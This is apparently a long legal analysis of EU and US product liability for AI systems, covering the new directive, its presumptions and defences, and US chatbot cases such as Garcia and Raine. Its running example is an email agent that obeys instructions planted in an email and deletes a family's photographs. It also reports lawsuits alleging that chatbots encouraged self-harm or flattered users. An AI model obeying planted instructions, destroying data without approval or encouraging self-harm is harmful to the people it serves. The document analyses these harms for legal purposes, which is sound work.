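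The customer would say that a tool for tidying storage has obviously malfunctioned if it erases the storage because a stranger asked it to. The developer would reply that nothing broke, because the model read an instruction and the agent carried it out, as it does thousands of times a day. The preamble limits the presumption to cases in which the existence of a defect is "undisputed". That word must refer to how clear the circumstances are, because otherwise any manufacturer could escape the presumption by disputing the defect, as the developer does here. A judge could accept either side's view of this deletion. The customer's position would be weaker if the agent had deleted one folder after misunderstanding an ambiguous request from the customer, since that looks more like an ordinary mistake.

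**Typical damage.** Once the customer has proven that the agent lacked a safeguard against permanent deletion, the loss of files is the kind of damage one would expect from that defect. Rimkutė gives the comparable example of a drone with a known navigation defect that crashes. The session record would probably prove that the defect caused the loss anyway, so this presumption of causation matters mainly if the record is missing.

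The presumption for **excessive difficulty** is the one written most clearly with AI in mind. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but need not prove the difficulty or, in a claim about an AI system, explain which of the system's characteristics cause it. The claimant must then show that a defect or a causal link is likely, a lower standard than the high probability that national courts often require.

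The presumption may be of little use in the case of the photographs, because the records should show what the agent read and did next, and the missing approval step is easy to understand. It would matter more to a claimant who says that months of conversations with a chatbot caused a psychiatric illness. Even complete transcripts could not show what would have happened without those conversations. The European Law Institute regards causation as a particular hurdle where a system's output only prompts a person to make a harmful decision.

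The directive does not define "excessive" or "likely". A court must also consider the disclosed evidence, so a claimant who never requested any will find it harder to argue that the difficulty remains.

### Breaches of the CRA and the AI Act

According to Rimkutė, a breach of a safety rule can affect a case in three ways. If the breach itself makes the product unsafe, the product is defective under Article 7. If the breach triggers the presumption, the customer does not have to prove that it made the product unsafe. Otherwise, the court weighs the rule as one of the circumstances. Rimkutė thinks a rule can count in this way even if it is not legally binding or the manufacturer has not broken it.

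A breach of the CRA's security requirements would be a natural basis for the presumption. They require protection against manipulation of data and commands, and the attack on the photographs was such a manipulation. But the requirements do not apply until December 2027, months after the deletion, so this customer cannot rely on a breach of them. Late reporting of an incident would not help the customer either, because it is not a lack of safety in the product. Even a prompt report could not have saved these photographs if theirs was the first attack.

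If the developer had launched the agent in January 2028, the customer could argue that it violated Annex I because text in an email could trigger permanent deletion. The developer would answer with its risk assessment and declaration of conformity. The customer could ask the court to order disclosure of the assessment, then check it for omissions. An assessment that covered stolen passwords at length but omitted planted instructions would be strong evidence for the customer.

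Bertolini expects the presumption to matter more in theory than in practice, because engineers typically follow the applicable standards and few non-compliant products will reach the market. This is plausible for products such as toasters but less convincing for agents, because their manufacturers will mostly assess their own products against general requirements that can be read in more than one way.

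Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) advises manufacturers to protect themselves by complying with safety standards before they become binding. This is sensible, but compliance is not a complete defence, because a court could find that the public is entitled to expect more than the legal minimum.

The delay of the AI Act's duties does not affect the claim over the photographs, because a consumer email agent is very unlikely to be a high-risk system. It matters more for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, where the duties now start on 2 August 2028. For almost twenty months after the PLD began to apply, a patient injured by such a system cannot base a presumption on the AI Act's requirements for robustness, human oversight or record-keeping. The lack of a record-keeping requirement matters particularly because, under the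 PLD's preamble, a product without legally required logging should be presumed defective. The patient may still rely on the medical device rules. If a court follows Rimkutė's reading, it could also treat the AI Act's postponed requirements as a sign of what people are entitled to expect.

The delay has less effect on product liability for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools. Their typical harm is discrimination, which the PLD does not cover. The European Union did not delay the Act's transparency duties, which apply from August 2026, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is not meant to protect their files.

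### How the developer would answer the photographs claim

The developer's best defence is to dispute the defect. It could produce tests showing that the agent ignored 998 of 1,000 planted messages and argue that no one can expect more. The customer should reply that the claim is about permanent deletion without approval, and that a cheap safeguard is still necessary even if the agent rarely obeys planted messages. At the tested rate, if a million users each received one such message, about 2,000 attacks would succeed.

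If the app offered an approval step and the customer had switched it off, the claim would be much weaker. The court would ask how the app presented the choice. A clear warning that the agent could then erase files permanently would help the developer, although a warning cannot excuse an unsafe design. The developer would get little help from a button that offered to stop the approval requests without mentioning that risk.

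The developer could defeat the claim, even if the agent was defective, by showing that the agent did not delete the photographs. For instance, the storage service might have lost them in a synchronisation error an hour earlier. The developer cannot defend itself by blaming the criminal who sent the message, because a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

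On these facts, the customer has a good case if the session record survives and the agent had no approval step. Without the record, they would depend on the storage company's data and on a court willing to draw inferences.

### Do the presumptions reverse the burden of proof?

According to its preamble, the directive eases the claimant's burden of proof without reversing it. Scholars disagree about whether it will do so in practice.

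Rimkutė argues that the presumptions change the nature of product liability. The 1985 directive was strict because it required claimants to prove a defect rather than fault and allowed few defences, and the new evidence rules make liability stricter. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI harm across borders, similarly describes the EU's reforms as moving some of the burden of proof to developers and as an early sign of a shift towards stricter liability.

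Bertolini warns that a lenient court could presume both the defect and the causal link, so that the claimant fully proves only the damage, while a conservative court could reject the same claim on the same facts. Victims would not know whether to sue, and companies would struggle to estimate their exposure or insure against it. Article 10 lets the manufacturer rebut every presumption, and the claimant must still show that a defect and a causal link are likely, so Bertolini goes too far in saying that the result could in some instances be absolute liability that the manufacturer cannot escape. The concern about unpredictability is better founded, because so much depends on undefined words.

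Bertolini also doubts that the rules will help many victims. Getting disclosure takes a separate dispute, and a manufacturer can delay it or hand over so much material that the victim cannot find what matters. Courts can partly remedy this by requiring the manufacturer to present the material understandably, but only if they find that proportionate. Bertolini thinks most of the presumptions only codify what national judges were already doing. The Court of Justice allowed something similar in a 2017 vaccine case, when it held that national courts could infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence without a scientific consensus. Yet the record under the old directive was poor, and Advocate's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025) says that its promise of liability without proof of fault "has rarely worked". Since courts could already draw such inferences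 under that directive, the new presumptions are less likely to bring a sudden improvement.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) analyses court cases and finds that claims about automated systems often fail before trial, because claimants need evidence to justify a request for disclosure but can get that evidence only through disclosure. Article 9 may not fully solve this problem. It requires only a plausible claim, which should help people who saw something go wrong, such as the customer with the suspicious email and the empty folder. But a person whose health app gave slightly wrong doses for a year may see nothing suspicious, and so may never ask for the records.

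The two views can be reconciled because they concern different stages of a claim. The presumptions could greatly help a claimant who has reached court with a lawyer, an expert and a set of records, but they don't help the claimant pay for any of these. An expert who can interpret test results for an AI agent might charge more than a court would award for the loss of a family's photographs, so a customer might rationally give up a claim they would probably win.

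Collective claims could make suing more worthwhile. The directive allows someone to sue on behalf of several victims, and Bertolini thinks class actions should ideally have a prominent role in product liability. Collective claims suit prompt injection cases because a criminal can send the same parcel notice to thousands of people who use the same agent. One set of test results and one expert could support the claim of every family whose photographs the agent deleted.

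## Which losses EU law compensates and which defences remain

A claimant who proves that an AI product was defective may still receive nothing, because EU product liability law pays only for certain kinds of loss. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the PLD, lists them:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
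- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim for these losses, though an insurer that has compensated a victim may take over the victim's claim.

### What counts as a covered loss

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe psychological harm as a medically certified condition that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment, so distress alone does not count. A user who develops clinical depression after months with a companion chatbot could meet this standard, but one who only feels humiliated by its replies could not.

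The rules on mixed use are stricter for data than for property. Suppose a freelance architect installs an AI battery manager on a laptop they use for both work and home, and a defect in the software sets the laptop on fire. The architect can claim for the laptop because they also used it privately. They can claim for their holiday videos, but not for their work drawings or an address book they used for both friends and clients. The legislators excluded partly professional data because they feared too many lawsuits.

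If the laptop's manufacturer had built in the battery manager, the architect could not claim for the laptop under the directive. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to any product damaged by a component that the product's own manufacturer integrated. The architect would have to rely on the contract of sale.

The directive also covers the financial consequences of a covered loss, such as medical bills and lost income. A violinist whose hand is crushed by a defective robot can therefore claim for cancelled concerts. If a booking agent cancels the same concerts by mistake, the violinist suffers a pure economic loss and cannot claim.

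The main financial loss from lost data is the cost of recovery, which may be zero if the victim has a backup. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), lets victims claim the cost of restoring their files. This would not help the family whose photographs an email agent erased if nobody can recover them. The photographs have almost no market value, so the family's compensation might depend on whether national law covers sentimental loss.

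The directive leaves compensation for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses to national law. Germany's draft law allowed such compensation, according to CMS. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, expect differences between countries to influence where claimants sue. Victims will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky notes. Member states may not cap a company's total liability.

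### Eight AI harms

The table shows only whether the directive covers each type of loss, not whether a victim could prove the claim. Except for the data protection entry, the last column is a general guide, because the rules differ between countries.

| Harm | Does the PLD cover the loss? | Other law that may help |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and the user suffers an injury | Yes, but liability for a chatbot's words is disputed | Negligence |
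| An AI heating controller overheats and damages a private home | Yes | Contract, negligence |
| An agent wipes a freelancer's laptop, including family videos and client files | The videos, but not the client files | Contract, negligence |
| A chatbot gives a wrong tax answer, and the user pays a penalty | No | Contract, negligence in some countries |
| A shopping agent sends a user's savings to a fraudster | No | Contract, payment law |
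| An agent wipes a company's database | No | Contract, negligence |
| A biased hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Equality law |
| A chatbot exposes a user's private conversations | No | Data protection law |

Injury and death from self-harm are covered losses, and relatives may claim for their own losses if national law allows it. The main legal obstacle is the rule that information is not a product. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a statement to the German parliament's legal committee, the law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026) concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice does not create product liability even if it injures someone. He argues that the concept of a defect is unsuited to balancing freedom of information against the protection of a person's reputation and privacy.

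That concern is more persuasive for a chatbot that defames someone than for one that encourages a user to self-harm. In the self-harm case, a court can ask whether the provider should have included a safeguard for users in crisis without deciding what people may publish. But if courts adopt Wagner's view, the family would have to sue under national negligence law and prove the provider was careless.

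**Lost money.** The wrong tax answer causes no injury and damages no property or data, so the penalty is a pure economic loss. The same would be true if an agent had filed the return itself. This limit also applies to money lost through agents that make payments. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details must bear any resulting losses. A European customer in that position could not use the directive to recover the money from the agent's developer, even if the agent was plainly defective.

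**Business losses.** The company with the wiped database cannot claim because it is not a natural person, and a sole trader could not claim because the data were used for professional purposes. Wagner calls the equivalent rule for property absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim for the damage, but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot. Member states probably cannot remove this distinction when they implement the directive, because the EU's Court of Justice rejected a French attempt to do so under the previous directive.

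Businesses can still use national law. German courts have let them claim for damaged property since a 1968 case about fowl plague, and the directive leaves such claims intact. For a company that bought an AI agent, the contract with the supplier is likely to matter at least as much.

**Discrimination and privacy violations** do not create liability under the directive "by themselves". If a rejected applicant developed diagnosed depression, the illness would be a covered loss, but the applicant would have to prove that the hiring tool was unsafe and not only unfair. A leak of private conversations does not destroy data, because the user still has the conversations. The user may be able to claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

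### Defects that arise after release

Even if the loss is covered, a company can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. Two of them will seldom help an AI developer. The first applies if the manufacturer never placed the product on the market or put it into service, for example because someone took it from the production process without the manufacturer's consent. A developer might use this defence if thieves published the weights of an unreleased model. The second applies if the manufacturer shows that the product was defective because the law required the dangerous feature.

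Another defence protects a manufacturer that shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. A bicycle maker can use it if a repair shop later damaged the brakes. For software, the defence is much weaker. It is unavailable if the defect results from any of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates;
- a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions;
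- the lack of an update necessary for safety;
- a substantial modification.

The law treats a manufacturer as controlling a product for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does so. Suppose a care robot lifts patients safely when it goes on sale in 2027, but a 2028 update to its model makes it grip too tightly and break a patient's rib. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the original robot was safe. It would also be liable if attackers developed new methods that made the robot unsafe and it had not released the security update needed to stop them.

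The PLD does not itself require manufacturers to provide updates. The CRA requires updates for the products it covers, but only during the support period. It is unclear whether a manufacturer loses control when that period ends. The PLD's definition of control depends on the ability to supply updates, and a developer that stops supporting an agent after five years may still have that ability. On a literal reading, the developer would remain responsible for later defects until claims expire. A court might find this harsh, but the opposite reading would let a manufacturer end its control by announcing that it had stopped issuing updates.

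The effect of this rule depends on how people receive the model. The developer of a browser chatbot controls the product for as long as it operates the service. An app maker that consented to using another company's model can also be responsible for defects that later updates introduce. In the preamble's example, a manufacturer that presents a television as including another company's video app is liable for a defect in the app, even one that appears only after the sale.

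The developer of downloadable weights has a better chance of using the defence, because it cannot install a corrected file on other people's computers. But the defence applies only to defects that arise after release. If a model already tended to follow planted instructions when it was released, the defect existed from the start, even if nobody noticed it for a year.

### The development risk defence

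Under the development risk defence, a company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If one university laboratory had published the flaw, the defence would probably fail even if the developer had never read the paper. A rival's secret discovery of the flaw might not defeat the defence, because that knowledge would not be accessible.

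Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer successfully used this defence under Germany's product liability statute. Few cases remain in which a manufacturer would need it, because German courts do not allow it for manufacturing defects and a product does not become defective merely because someone later invents better safety technology.

AI developers could try to revive the defence, because they know what kinds of mistakes models make but cannot predict every input that will cause one. Suppose an agent that orders meals for a care home misreads an unusual phrase in a resident's notes and orders a dish containing nuts, and the resident has a severe allergic reaction. The developer could say that no test would have found this phrase among the practically unlimited phrases a nurse might write. The resident would reply that the defect was the agent's tendency to misread notes,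 combined with the lack of a separate allergy check, and that specialists already knew about that tendency.

The resident has the better argument. The defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not predict the particular accident. A manufacturer that knows some of its brakes will fail cannot rely on not knowing which ones. The defence also does not cover a weakness that researchers have discovered but cannot fix, such as the general susceptibility of language models to prompt injection.

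Under this reading, the defence would still be available for a new type of failure, even though everyone knows that models make mistakes. For example, the maker of an early email agent would have had a much stronger case before anyone had described prompt injection. This answers an objection the developer could raise, that the reading makes the defence useless for AI although the legislators kept it for all products.

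Even then, the defence might protect a developer only briefly. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release or while the manufacturer controls the product. Under the German bill, if the manufacturer keeps control after release, the relevant time is when that control ends. A developer that still runs the model would therefore have to follow new research, and could not rely on the defence once a flaw was discoverable. The directive gives no grace period for developing a fix.

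Member states may exclude the defence. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland excludes it generally, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to particular types of product, show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest, and notify the European Commission. Possible grounds include public security and public health, according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union.

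A government could try to justify excluding the defence for AI by comparing AI with genetic engineering, where German law is stricter even though the risks are especially hard to foresee. Wagner opposes extending the exclusion to more types of product and thinks any exclusion should apply to all products, but the directive does not allow countries to introduce such a general exclusion now. Because the defence rarely succeeds, excluding it for AI would probably change few results, but it would spare claimants an expensive dispute between experts about what was discoverable.

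### Attackers and careless victims

If a criminal uses prompt injection to make a defective agent destroy someone's files, the developer must still pay the victim in full under Article 13. The preamble mentions third parties who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. The developer may try to recover money from the attacker under national law if it can find them.

Under this rule, the company that made the defective product bears the risk that the attacker cannot be traced or cannot pay. Without it, liability for insecure software would achieve little, because such software causes harm mainly through attacks. But a successful attack does not by itself prove a defect. If a state-backed team needed months to break into a consumer app, a court might decide that the app was as secure as people were entitled to expect.

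A victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate compensation. If a court finds a user one-quarter responsible for an €8,000 loss, the user might receive €6,000. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. This could affect a person who keeps running an old open-weight model after its developer has released a safer version. Someone who uses a chatbot in a browser has nothing to install, so the provider cannot make the same argument.

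Under the German bill, another person's carelessness can also reduce the victim's compensation. For example, if someone lends a laptop to a friend who ignores a clear warning from an AI agent, the owner may receive less compensation for damage to the laptop.

In a self-harm case, the provider might argue that the user's own act caused the injury. National law determines whether that act counts as fault. The argument would be weak if the defect was the lack of a safeguard for people in crisis, because such a safeguard would have been meant to protect users from harming themselves.

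### Time limits

A victim has three years to sue. The period begins when they know, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company that may be liable. Someone injured by an AI app may identify its maker immediately but learn only later which company developed the model, so the period for suing the model's developer could begin later.

Claims also expire ten years after the product enters the market, even if the victim has not yet discovered the defect, unless they have already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years for injuries whose symptoms are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but smaller updates do not.

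| Event | When claims expire |
|---|---|
| A company launches an AI app in March 2027 | March 2037 |
| It releases a minor update in March 2030 | Still March 2037 |
| It installs a new model in March 2032 that substantially modifies the app | March 2042 for the modified app |

If the app was never substantially modified and a minor update introduced a dangerous defect in January 2037, victims would have only about two months to sue. With the new model introduced in 2032, someone injured in 2038 could still claim, but the developer might argue that the change was only a minor update. The victim would then need the developer's old risk assessments and test results to show that the new model created new hazards.

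## How US courts apply product liability to AI systems

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case, so the same claim against a chatbot's maker could succeed in one state and fail in another.

Claimants usually rely on several legal theories. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued its developer, OpenAI, in San Francisco. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and it bases each allegation on both strict liability and negligence. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a Tech Justice Law complaint over another suicide, a mother makes the same four claims. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail, but a family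 can still win in negligence.

### Is a chatbot a product?

US judges often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, can be products if people distribute and use them much like tangible property, but services cannot. A developer can therefore argue that a chatbot is an intangible service. A claimant can reply that the developer supplies the same chatbot to millions of people, much as a utility supplies electricity. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that the Restatement's notes mention numerous commentators who urged courts to treat software as a product.

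Claimants face a further problem because judges generally do not treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and strict liability might discourage people from sharing them. The EU's Court of Justice reached much the same result thirty years later in the horseradish case.

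The court in *Winter* made an exception that may help people harmed by chatbots. It accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. A chatbot is partly like the encyclopedia in that case, because it writes prose for people to interpret, and partly like a compass, because it is a technical tool that a company designed and tested.

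Later courts extended the rule about ideas to entertainment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (M.D. Fla. 2025), the leading ruling on chatbots, discusses several of these cases. In one, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas.

Other courts have allowed claims about how an app works, as opposed to what it communicates. In 2022, a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Courts disagree about social media. In 2023, a California state judge found Facebook more like a service but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. A federal judge there allowed product claims over particular functions of several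 platforms.

### What the court decided in Garcia

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, and its two founders and Google. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

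Judge Conway distinguished complaints about the app's content from complaints about its design. Garcia's objections to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. Her complaints about design were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects.

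Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says Judge Conway's ruling rejected the argument that software and AI tools can never be products. That is accurate, but she did not hold that all software is a product or that a language model's answers are products.

Judge Conway's distinction works well for an age check but less well for a model's way of speaking. If a developer trains a chatbot to flatter its users, the developer could call the flattery expression because users encounter it only as words, while a claimant could call it design because the training affects every conversation. Her treatment of human mannerisms favours the claimant, but she did not explain how to separate a model's manner from its message. One possible test is whether the claimant can describe the defect without relying on the content of any particular answer.

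The claims against Google matter for foundation model developers. Under Florida law, a company that makes a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Judge Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public, but Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied cloud services tailored to the app. By the same reasoning, a developer that only sells access to a standard model may be less likely to be held liable than one whose engineers help a customer adapt it.

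The judge also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product, because some Google employees had earlier warned about the risks of its models. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not consider what Google might have done to correct the problems after those warnings. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it applies to any ruling made before the defendant has presented evidence.

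The case never reached a jury because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*). *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court had ruled on whether the app was a product. Other judges may follow the trial judge's ruling, but they don't have to.

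### Two tests for a defective design

Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's highest court chose this test in 2015. The test resembles the PLD's, and Raine's parents rely on it in their suit, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The consumer expectations test suits the worst chatbot cases. California courts allow it only if jurors can judge the design from everyday experience, and otherwise apply the risk-utility test. Jurors do not need an expert to tell them that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal child. They would find it harder to decide how often people expect a chatbot to miss a dangerous combination of medicines.

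Under the **risk-utility test**, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and asks whether the maker should have chosen a safer design. The Restatement (Third) requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

California law is more favorable to claimants. Since a 1978 decision by the state's highest court, a claimant has had to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could help the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, though they will probably still propose safer designs, because a jury is more likely to blame a company that had an obvious alternative.

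### What a safer chatbot would look like

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts over several weeks, and the chatbot responds warmly but never directs them to help. After the teenager's death, the family sues in a state that requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design.

The family's lawyer could propose several alternative designs. In a petition filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), families complain of humanlike mannerisms, heightened flattery, features that prolong conversations and a memory that stores intimate details. Each complaint implies an alternative, such as a chatbot that remembers less or disagrees more. The lawyer could also propose an age check, an alert to parents, or a system that detects a crisis and interrupts the conversation to offer a way to reach a person.

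The best evidence that a safeguard was feasible is that the developer already uses a similar one. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI has technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). If this is true, OpenAI could stop a conversation, but it may not have been able to recognise a crisis as reliably as it recognises requests for copyrighted material, because people often express despair indirectly.

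A safeguard that a developer adds later can also be evidence. ThePrint reported that OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents after the Raines sued. In strict liability cases, California courts let claimants use such improvements to argue that the earlier design was defective. Federal courts generally do not, but they may admit the evidence if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible.

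**Safety.** The lawyer also has to show that the alternative design would probably have prevented the harm. An expert could give the model the conversation that preceded a dangerous reply, then generate the next reply 100 times with the original design and 100 times with the proposed one. If 30 of the original design's replies were dangerous but only two of the new design's were, the family would have strong evidence that the new design was safer at that point. The expert could not replay the rest of the conversation, because the teenager would have responded differently to a different reply. The expert could simulate the teenager's responses, but the developer would dispute the simulation.

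The family also needs access to the right version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn it from public use, the family will have to obtain access through the lawsuit.

**Costs to other users.** A design that would have helped this teenager might harm others, and the Restatement does not accept an alternative that creates dangers as great as those it removes. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of conversations in which a user is in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis, the results for a million conversations would be as follows:

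- the detector correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 conversations that involve a crisis;
- it wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000.

More than nine in ten flagged conversations would therefore be false alarms. These would do little harm if the app only displayed a crisis line number. Ending the conversation would do more harm, because it would frustrate novelists and nurses and might leave a distressed person with no one to talk to. The family's lawyer would do better to propose the crisis line and a gradual handover than an automatic shutdown.

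### Failure to warn and negligence

A product can also be defective if its maker did not warn of a foreseeable danger that users would not recognise themselves. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" warns of wrong answers but does not warn parents that a child might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the mother should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or used parental controls. Judge Conway found it sufficient that the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. But under Florida law, a claimant can lose if they ignored a warning the company provided or already knew about the risk.

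Under the Restatement (Third), a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. This limits the protection developers get from adding warnings, which is much cheaper than redesigning a model.

A negligence claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, but does not have to prove that the chatbot is a product. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of her son. Judge Conway instead found a duty because, according to the complaint, the defendants knew the app's dangers and created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing it.

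A family that fails to convince a court that an AI system is a product may be at less of a disadvantage than it seems. In design cases, negligence and the risk-utility test overlap heavily, because both depend on whether a reasonable company would have chosen a safer design. Strict liability has a clearer advantage over negligence where the claimant can use the consumer-expectations test or, in California, make the manufacturer justify its design.

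### What courts ruled in 2026

Raine's case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered coordination of 12 suits that families and users had filed against OpenAI across California. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. The order paused the cases, including any argument about whether the complaints stated a valid claim, until a trial judge took over. Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

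In April, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, until a state lawsuit over the mother's death is resolved. He doubted that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not approve the estate's claims, though the title of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could give that impression.

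The same month, a California judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to give the chat logs to the woman he was allegedly threatening, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order lasted only until a further hearing in May.

| Case | Court and date | Ruling | Is the chatbot a product? |
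|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court in Florida, May 2025 | Most claims could proceed | Yes, for claims about the app's design |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, including *Raine* | California state court, February 2026 | The court coordinated 12 suits | Not decided |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the Soelberg case | Federal court in California, April 2026 | The suit did not have to wait for the state case | Not decided |
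| Suit by an alleged stalking victim | California state court, April 2026 | OpenAI had to keep the account locked for a few weeks | Not decided |

Of these rulings, only *Garcia* accepts a product claim, and none rejects one. The clearest rejections come from the older cases about games and books and from the state ruling on Facebook. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

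### What the new suits allege

OpenAI alone faced more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

**Suicide and mental illness.** Five of the eight cases in the families' original petition for coordination involve deaths, two of them of minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the claimants, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. At the same time, the organisation announced suits by two adults who say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. A North Carolina couple has also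 sued Google, alleging that its Gemini model, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

**Medical advice.** Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. This case could test the rule about ideas more directly than the suicide cases do. The woman allegedly relied on dangerous advice, as the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia did, but ChatGPT allegedly wrote the advice specifically for her.

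**Violence against others.** Seven families of victims of a Canadian school shooting sued OpenAI in April, alleging that the company decided not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

**State governments.** On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite a break-in by OpenAI's agents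 at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California has sued separately over the break-in.

To win on the deception charge, a state has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers, but it does not have to prove, as families do, that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design existed. A win on this charge would not establish that ChatGPT's design was defective.

### Section 230

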